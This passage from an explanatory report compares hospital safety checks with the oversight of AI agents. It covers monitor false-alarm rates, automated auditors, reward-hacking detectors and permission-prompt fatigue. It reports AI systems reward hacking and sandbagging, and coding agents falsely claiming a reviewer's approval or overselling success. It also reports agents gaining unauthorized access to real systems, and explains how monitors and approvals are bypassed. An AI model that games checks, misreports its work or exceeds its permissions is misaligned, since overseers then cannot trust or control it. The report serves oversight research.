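Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so the two groups worked more alike than the trial's design suggests. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the rule, but weaker evidence on whether extra open records cause errors. In the emergency department, however, those clinicians had a single record open in only 35% of sessions, and the two groups' error rates were still almost equal.

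Within the unrestricted group, errors did rise with the number of open records, but most of that association disappeared when the researchers accounted for clinical setting. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's interview *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, Adelman suggested that several open records are a sign of a busy workplace, and that the interruptions there, which a one-record limit doesn't prevent, cause the errors.

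The limit may have added errors of its own. Southern, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records*, surveyed the trial's participants, and 43% of those still reachable answered. Of the clinicians with the limit, 42.7% were satisfied with their setup, compared with 96.2% of the others. Some with the limit said they borrowed colleagues' log-ins to open a second record, or gave orders aloud. They also described forgotten tasks and abandoned orders. Nobody counted these errors, and the retract-and-reorder measure could not have detected an order a doctor never placed. When Weatherford and colleagues revised the federal guide, they removed the recommendation, citing both the trial and the workarounds.

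Patient photographs have worked better, and they require no action from the doctor. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration. Retract-and-reorder events occurred in 133 of every 100,000 orders with a photo on the screen and 186 without one. After adjustment for how sick the patients were and other differences, the odds were 43% lower with a photo. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on the cameras.

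Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found nearly the same association in three children's hospitals, with 40% lower adjusted odds across 3.4 million ordering sessions. Neither study assigned photos at random, so something else about the photographed patients could explain part of the difference. Patients in intensive care had about twice the odds of an error but less than half the odds of having a photo. Black and Hispanic children were also less likely to have one, and the hospitals did not photograph babies under six months.

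A later study compared showing no photo with three ways of showing one: in the banner at the top of the record, in a pop-up that the doctor had to click, or in both. All three significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner worked about as well as the pop-up, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, an account from AHRQ, the US agency that funds much of this research. The account gives no error rates. The study's four groups match those of a randomized trial with an enrollment of 10,426 listed on Syfrah (2018), a website that republishes trial registrations, so the evidence for photos is probably stronger than the two earlier studies alone suggest.

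Changing the names on a list can help too. Hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson", so intensive care units had lists of nearly identical names. When Adelman and colleagues had one unit include the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after comparison in one 50-bed unit, but the Joint Commission has required distinct names since 2019.

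### Defaults that nobody reads

A wrong-patient error happens when a doctor enters an order for the wrong person, but a wrong default goes through if the doctor doesn't notice that it doesn't suit the patient.

In the interview studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, clinicians said that the screens for verifying or changing an order were slow, and that the number of steps frustrated them and led to inattentive clicking. One clinician admitted to ordering in a hurry and relying on the pharmacist to catch any errors. But when the dose is an ordinary one, a pharmacist can't tell whether the doctor chose it or never looked at it.

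A number can act as a default without anyone intending it, as the stocked tablet sizes did for the doctors in Philadelphia. Westbrook and colleagues proposed putting the most common option first on a menu. This would probably prevent errors overall, though a careless click would then produce the common order for an unusual patient. Removing defaults altogether would probably be worse, since in Raban and colleagues' test of newer software, better presets did more to prevent old errors than warnings or blocks did.

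Doctors sometimes change the details of an order soon after placing it. According to one large health system's logs, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour. Spector and colleagues classified only about 3% of the cancelled orders as wrong-patient events. In another 29%, the clinician re-entered the order for the same patient with a detail changed. These included 20,153 changes of dose and 12,353 changes of frequency. In a report to the funder, Adelman (2022) found that interviews confirmed 77% of the wrong-dose events and 87% of the wrong-frequency events that a search had flagged.

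Some of these errors presumably began as unread defaults, but the logs don't show which. The logs probably also miss most errors that begin that way. A doctor who orders a scan for the wrong patient may soon look for it in the right patient's record and find it missing, but one who accepts a wrong default dose without reading it would still find an order in the right place.

### Wrong transcripts and inherited settings

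People who oversee AI systems also pick cases from lists and work with settings that someone else chose. The risk that a reviewer might judge the wrong transcript is inferred from medicine, but it is plausible because an evaluation may run the same task on the same model dozens of times. The resulting transcripts open identically and differ only in a run number, so they are at least as easy to confuse as two newborns called Babygirl. A reviewer who leaves a flagged session to answer a colleague's question could return to a different session and enter the verdict there. Names can also cause errors in the tools, as when the fictional target of a safety test had the same name as a real company.

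If the medical findings carry over, putting more space between the rows would prevent only a small share of these mistakes, and limiting reviewers to one open session might prevent none. A cue on the verdict screen that identifies the case at a glance, such as a line describing the agent's task, would work better. A confirmation box that repeats the run number would be a weak check, because reviewers can click it without remembering which run they meant to choose.

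A monitor needs an alarm threshold, and a judge model needs a scoring prompt. Somebody chooses these defaults with a particular model and task in mind, and later users get the same ones unless they change them. A standing approval that covers more than the user intended works in much the same way. It is again an inference that teams leave such settings alone when the model or task changes, but researchers have documented how much the settings can matter.

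### Automated auditors

Much of the evidence concerns Petri, a tool that tests AI models for bad behavior. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer system, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. The invented files and instructions often look artificial, and a target that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript from real use and asked which was the test. The judge mistook the audit for real use in 4.6% of comparisons without the resources and 32.8% with them. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. Each figure is an average over 50 audits,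 all on coding tasks that tempted the target to hack an impossible test.

The extra realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, engaged in reward hacking. The resources also did not work in every scenario. In one where the target learned that it would be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario itself, which raised the rate to 15.0%. They scored only the final branch of each audit, reasoning that the auditor had usually tried hardest by then. This rule is reasonable, but it misses bad behavior that appeared only in an earlier branch.

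Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, asked whether such additions change the verdict. They used two auditor models and two targets, ran about 20 audits for each combination, and averaged the scores of three judge models. The table gives the mean reward-hacking scores on Petri's default scale, which runs from 1 to 10. "Transcripts" means the auditor could read records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract.

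| Auditor and target | Nothing added | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

As a target, Grok 4.5 appears to behave almost faultlessly in one of these set-ups and very badly in another. A developer who ran Petri with nothing added would get a score of 1.7 or 4.8, depending on which model did the auditing. The study's other two behaviors, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, also varied between pairs of models, but neither addition consistently affected them.

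The transcripts explain little of the increase. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract, most of the effect remained, probably because the auditor could learn from it what to look for and how to provoke it. With five scenarios borrowed from Kissane and colleagues, adding transcripts no longer raised the scores, while adding codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. When the judges instead scored those audits with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, neither effect was statistically significant, so the grading scale could be one reason why the earlier study found no change in reward hacking.

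It isn't clear which score to believe. A codebase might tie the auditor to a scenario with few chances to cheat, and the low score would then be an artifact of the tool. Or the target might cheat less because the work looks real, and the low score would then better indicate how it behaves in use. The judges' realism ratings rose clearly in only two of the four pairs, the same two in which the codebase cut reward hacking. That fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. If the first is right, making an audit more realistic could falsely reassure a developer, though neither study followed a release decision to see whether that happened.

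Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on a result. Reading individual transcripts also helps. In one of their sycophancy audits, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so nothing ran and there was no behavior to judge. The audit still received the lowest possible score, which is also the score a perfectly behaved target would receive.

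## What happens when a monitor raises more alarms than people can check?

Reading individual transcripts can expose a faulty audit, but a company's agents may take millions of actions, and its staff can review only a small fraction of them. A monitor is meant to pick out the ones worth reviewing. But when misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are true. A better catch rate would barely change that share, since a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of true alarms to about 9%.

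The share of flags that are real is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the base rate, r is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this formula to a monitor that checks a million cases and catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful cases per million | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
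| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |

The last row uses a base rate of 2%, which is realistic for some behaviors. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe monitor evasion, such as falsely claiming that a review agent had approved a change, and about 2% contained severe overselling of success. These rates are per session. A session can contain many actions, most of them harmless, so the base rate is lower for a monitor that judges each action separately. Break-ins and sabotage are presumably much rarer than overselling.

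### When spot checks would catch more

If each flag takes five minutes to check, the 10,094 flags in the first example would take one reviewer about 21 working weeks. Reviewers with that backlog will leave some flags unread and may dismiss true flags along with false ones. Let u be the share of true flags that reviewers open and uphold, and s the share of harmful actions that staff would catch through spot checks without a monitor. If the monitor replaces the spot checks, it leaves people worse off when r × u < s.

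For example, if overloaded reviewers uphold only a quarter of the true flags, the company catches about 24 of the 100 harmful actions, even though the monitor flagged 95. If spot checks would have caught 30, the monitor has caused the company to miss six more, and those six are facilitated errors.

However, a monitor easily beats purely random spot checks. If the same reviewers spent their 21 weeks on 10,094 actions chosen at random, they would read about 1% of the total and find one harmful action. A flagged action is 94 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, so reviewers would have to become extremely careless with flags before random checks did better. The main danger is replacing well-targeted checks, such as an experienced engineer's habit of reading every change to the payment system.

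Random checks also do better if the harmful actions are all instances of the same bad behavior. A random 1% sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 100 harmful actions, which may be enough to reveal the problem. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) argue on economic grounds that rare random audits can deter misconduct too, provided that some evidence remains after agents try to conceal it and that agents can't learn in advance which actions an auditor will pick.

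### How often doctors override drug alerts

Hospitals have collected data on ignored alarms for decades. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 later and overlapping studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction warnings, and notes that such rates have stayed high for 20 years.

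Doctors may override a correct alert about an interaction because they already know about it and plan to monitor it, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, independent reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. In another, on doses for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 48% of the correct warnings.

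The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, and from zero to 95% for drug interactions alone. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so the variation probably comes from differences between hospitals, their alerts and the criteria for an appropriate override.

Even within one hospital, how often overrides were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. In one study from that review, which covered a 793-bed teaching hospital for three years, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, including 98% of those for duplicate drugs and 96.5% of those for allergies. But when the software recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, a problem that an overall override rate would not show.

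Evidence that overriding alerts injures patients is limited. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, patients had adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the three also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for drug injuries from inappropriate overrides, and record an increase in all five. But two of those five are the studies in which the older van der Sijs review reported few or no preventable events, so the list is weaker evidence of harm than it appears.

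An inappropriate override may also be just a missed error. It counts as a facilitated error if the alert displaced another check, as when doctors in Philadelphia left allergy checks to the pharmacists. The override studies don't compare wards with and without alerts, so they can't show how often alerts displace other checks.

### Too many alerts, or irrelevant ones?

Doctors might override alerts because there are too many to read or because most of them don't matter. If volume is the problem, a hospital could spread the alerts over more people, but that would do little about alerts that nobody needs.

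Some evidence suggests that clinicians pay less attention to alerts when they receive more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at a single point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses with sicker patients may get more alerts and also have less time to read them. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose.

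But alert volume does not reliably predict override rates across hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 323 alerts per 100 inpatient drug orders and 38 per 100 outpatient orders. Clinicians overrode 95% of them. The hospital with the 92% override rate had only about 8 interaction alerts per 100 orders. The comparison is rough because doctors there may also have seen other types of alert. However, van der Sijs and colleagues also found no relationship between alert volume and override rates, though they had few studies to work with.

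The evidence on relevance is stronger. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. A doctor whose patient has taken two drugs together for months without trouble learns little from a warning about them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against medical records and judged 7.3% clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of all alerts that were relevant was probably higher.

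Other alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a newly admitted patient's home medications. The reminder also appeared when an outpatient clinician, who had no part in the admission, opened the record.

If irrelevance is the main cause, doctors should accept more alerts once someone removes the unimportant ones. The primary-care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened their interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of them, compared with 8% at the hospital with the 92% override rate. The practices differed from the hospital in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap. Even with screening, clinicians still made many bad decisions. The researchers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged nearly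 a third inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Irrelevance therefore seems to explain more of the high override rates than volume does. Volume may still contribute to wrong overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that a doctor dismisses a true warning without considering it. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because lowering the alert threshold usually adds alerts and makes the average alert less relevant.

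### False alarms from AI monitors

A drug alert interrupts the doctor who placed the order, much as a permission prompt interrupts an agent's user. Flags from an AI monitor often go to a review queue instead. Reviewers should have more time for each flag, but they still get irrelevant ones, because an agent that fails honestly can look like one that cheats.

Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated office task for *Hacking or Just Failing?* to test whether monitors can tell cheating from honest failure. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed every run to check whether the agent had done either. In 60 runs, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, tried to cheat in 14, failed honestly in 35 and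 succeeded honestly in 9. The results exclude the other two runs, which involved a different trick.

The monitors read a log of each run and a summary of what had changed. With one prompt, the monitor had to fill in a checklist of the two known tricks. With the other, it had to judge whether the task was complete and whether the agent had manipulated the score.

| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
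|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two questions | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two questions | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the Llama monitor's prompt only replaced one kind of error with the other. Giving it more evidence didn't help much either. With the checklist prompt, adding the summary of changes helped it catch three more attempts but doubled its false alarms on honest failures, from 10 to 20. In a later study with many more honest runs, the same monitor and prompt flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes, so it was not reacting mainly to failure. The fixed rules look best partly because they nearly repeat the definition of cheating that Kezendirane used to label the runs.

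Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders from outside the task. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but flagged none of the 25 runs. With the checklist prompt and the plain log, Llama flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But all its explanations wrongly said that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked the log would find the explanation false and could reasonably dismiss a true flag. The share of true flags that reviewers uphold may therefore depend on the monitor's explanations as well as its accuracy.

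These were small agents on one artificial task. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as monitors on a wider range of material: 5,021 responses and agent logs from six public collections. With the same cut-off for all models, the share of clean cases wrongly flagged ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If 2% of 10,000 sessions involved cheating, those rates would mean about 216 and 3,459 false alarms, against at most 200 true ones. GPT-5 Nano tends to give high suspicion scores, so raising its cut-off would remove some false alarms, but the model would also miss more cheating.

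The four strongest monitors that Quan and colleagues could test on every collection were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on logs of agents using tools over many steps than on the other material. The main reason was that they missed more reward hacking. These logs also differed in length and type of task, so tool use may not have caused the drop. Still, the logs are the closest match to what monitors check in practice.

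Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found that newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, also raised more false alarms when they caught more of the real cases. They used agent logs that human reviewers had already labeled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test). They concluded that the auditors were extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable where a company must catch nearly every case.

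Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions contain misconduct, and an auditor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 650 flags, of which 490 are false. A reviewer can't rely on any single flag, but an analyst who knows the catch rate (r) and the false-alarm rate (f) can still estimate the share of sessions with misconduct (p) from the share flagged (q). The formula is p = (q − f) / (r − f), which here gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 6%, the same 650 flags would imply that only 0.7% of sessions contained misconduct.

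### Dismissed flags at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review queue that fell behind. The company trains its Claude models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks scored automatically. A faulty environment may reward a model for cheating or set a problem that can't be solved honestly. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to decide on each one. By spring 2026 Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

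In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put them back only after someone had fixed them.

Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have stayed. Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags were dismissed or how many flags were false, so outsiders can't calculate the share of correct flags that reviewers upheld. The company suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed that July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

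A low base rate probably doesn't explain these dismissals. If a tenth of environments are defective, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 91% of its flags will be correct. Either the monitors' false-alarm rate was much higher than 1%, or reviewers dismissed flags for other reasons, such as lack of time. Anthropic's planned fixes address both possibilities. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work with the staff who own the environments to make the monitors more precise.

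As with drug alerts, the dismissals added errors only if they reassured staff who would otherwise have gone on looking for faults.

### Tiers, stronger monitors and a second stage

Hospitals have tried to reduce the burden by sorting alerts into tiers so that the most serious ones stand out, with mixed results. At one British hospital in van der Sijs and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose warnings and 53% of low-level ones. For interaction warnings the rates were much closer, at 85% and 93%. In a Boston study, doctors overrode high-level interaction alerts slightly more often than low-level ones. Tiers seem to help only if doctors find the top-tier alerts more useful. A hospital can also turn its top tier into hard stops, but these cause other problems when they block the right drug.

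Removing alerts may work better than labeling them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one academic medical center withdrew a system that produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The redesigned version produced 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it more readily, although the review gives no figure for this. Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and suppresses them. According to the 2026 review that described the British nurses, both this method and tiering have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies. Such software could also suppress alerts that prescribers are wrong to ignore. At the 793-bed hospital, it might have learned to hide the kidney warnings that doctors were almost always wrong to override.

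For AI monitors, the most direct remedy is a more capable model, and Kezendirane's comparison of Gemini with Llama supports this. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares ways of detecting shortcuts in models' code. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the detectors caught between 68% and 98% of shortcuts. That is a large gain where shortcuts are common. But for harms that occur once in 10,000 actions, about 99% of even the best detector's flags would be false, because the share of false flags at that base rate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

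Training can raise or lower a monitor's false-positive rate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor model for concerning findings, and it learned to manufacture them. They then changed the reward so that a judge compared pairs of investigations, and they added targets with nothing wrong to the training. When these harmless targets made up half the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. They found the harmless targets necessary to keep false positives low.

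A second automated stage can in principle make the queue much shorter. In the opening example, suppose a second monitor re-examines the 10,094 flags, keeps 95% of the true ones and discards 99% of the false. Reviewers would receive about 190 flags, nearly half of them true, but about five more harms would be missed. This assumes that the second monitor rarely flags the same harmless actions as the first. If it discarded only half of the false alarms, more than 98% of the remaining flags would still be false.

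Some evidence supports staged designs, but more for reducing computation than for improving accuracy. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a first stage that triggers a fuller audit only when something looks suspicious. In two simulated systems, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each, this stage cut the amount of text the auditing model processed by more than 80%. The audit caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but it did equally well without the first stage. Twenty harmless runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a monitor that wrongly flags 10% of such runs would still raise no false alarms in 20 runs about one time in eight. One of the flagging rules added eight detections and one false alarm on a larger set of tasks, but two detections and five false alarms on another set.

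Combining different kinds of checks can also reduce misses. In Kezendirane's test, Gemini and the fixed rules together caught all 14 attempts to cheat and raised one false alarm among the 35 honest failures. Neither caught the agent that completed extra orders.

An automated second stage, like human reviewers, can wrongly dismiss true flags. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to AI agents. As Hall and Thompson recount, the investigators warned that one of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose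 transcript it was reading. A second stage with that tendency could clear an agent because the agent's own account sounded reasonable.

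## What do people do when a safeguard keeps interrupting them?

When a drug alert interrupts doctors, they often override it. Nurses and programmers have found other ways to bypass their safeguards, some of which leave a record of a check that nobody made.

### Barcode checks at the bedside

Hospitals use barcode scanners to catch mistakes at the last step, when a nurse gives the drug. The nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and an alarm sounds if they don't match the order. Three years after the Philadelphia study of prescribing software, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) reported how nurses used these scanners at five US hospitals in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners and analyzed a month of logs from four of the hospitals.

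Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround to barcode scanning of patients and their drugs. Some nurses made spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs or the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. Others carried several patients' scanned drugs on one cart, or scanned one package several times instead of scanning each one. Some muted the alarm so that it wouldn't disturb patients.

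Many of the 31 causes were practical. Wristbands got soaked or chewed, batteries died, and some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one.

In the month covered by the logs, nurses recorded 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations without a confirming scan of the drug. For patients' wristbands, the figure was 4.2%. In more than three quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan. These figures don't measure workarounds, because a nurse who scans a copy of a wristband on a doorjamb triggers no override, and one who overrides a torn barcode but reads the label carefully may have done nothing unsafe.

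Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observed 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when there were six or more patients per nurse, and 3.6 times as high on the evening round as in the morning. Nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that workload matters more than unfamiliarity. An earlier analysis of the same data by van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, though heavy workloads could have contributed to both.

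The scanners still seem to do much more good than harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies in which scanners reduced medication errors by 65% to 86%. At four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alarms in one year, for example by fetching a different drug. The researchers did not count the errors that the workarounds caused.

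### Records of checks that did not happen

For an individual patient, a workaround can be worse than having no scanner. Without a scanner, a nurse would read the wristband or ask the patient's name, but a hurried nurse who has one might scan a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb and give the drug. If the patients have changed rooms since the copy was put there, the drug may go to the wrong person. The record will still show a successful match, so a colleague who later wonders why the patient is drowsy will have less reason to suspect a mix-up.

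The record can also be wrong about the treatment. Koppel and colleagues describe nurses who documented a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it, because the software prompted them right after the scan. If the patient then refused the drug, a doctor who trusted the record might conclude that it wasn't working and raise the dose. The record can also show the wrong dose. If a nurse gives 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe, it shows 10 mg unless the nurse takes extra steps to correct it.

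An override is safer than scanning a spare copy of a patient's wristband in one respect, because the software logs the override and prompts the nurse for a reason. If thousands of entries mention unreadable wristbands, managers can buy better ones. They may never learn of the problem if nurses scan spare copies instead.

### Prompts that users approve almost every time

Programmers who use coding agents face similar interruptions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the time of its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent in a one-week sample.

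Like high override rates for drug alerts, these figures don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users who want the work done differently, and some may come from users reading plans more closely.

OpenAI has described what its users do when the prompts get in their way. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits, including using the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, list three responses:

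- Some users turn all the limits off.
- Some write standing approvals that are too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python".
- Some approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

The "python" rule names only one program, but it permits almost anything because Python runs whatever code a file contains. One user had given standing approval for a command that starts another copy of Codex with the limits off.

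Other developers see the same habits. Claude Code users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks off, and Kiro users start 13.4% that way. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python.

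Some users admit that they approve requests carelessly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

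Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help much if it contains too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script contains. We can't tell from these counts how often each problem occurs, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

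Some users who stop reading prompts supervise the agent in other ways. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they stepped in while the agent was working, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterward. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* cites usage data showing that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A programmer who turns off the prompts and watches the work may be better protected than one who clicks through every prompt.

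As with drug alerts, an unread prompt adds errors only if someone relies on it instead of another safeguard. For example, a manager might give an agent access to a customer database because a person approves every command.

### How many dangerous actions people catch

Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. None of their own code or data was at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

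Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands.

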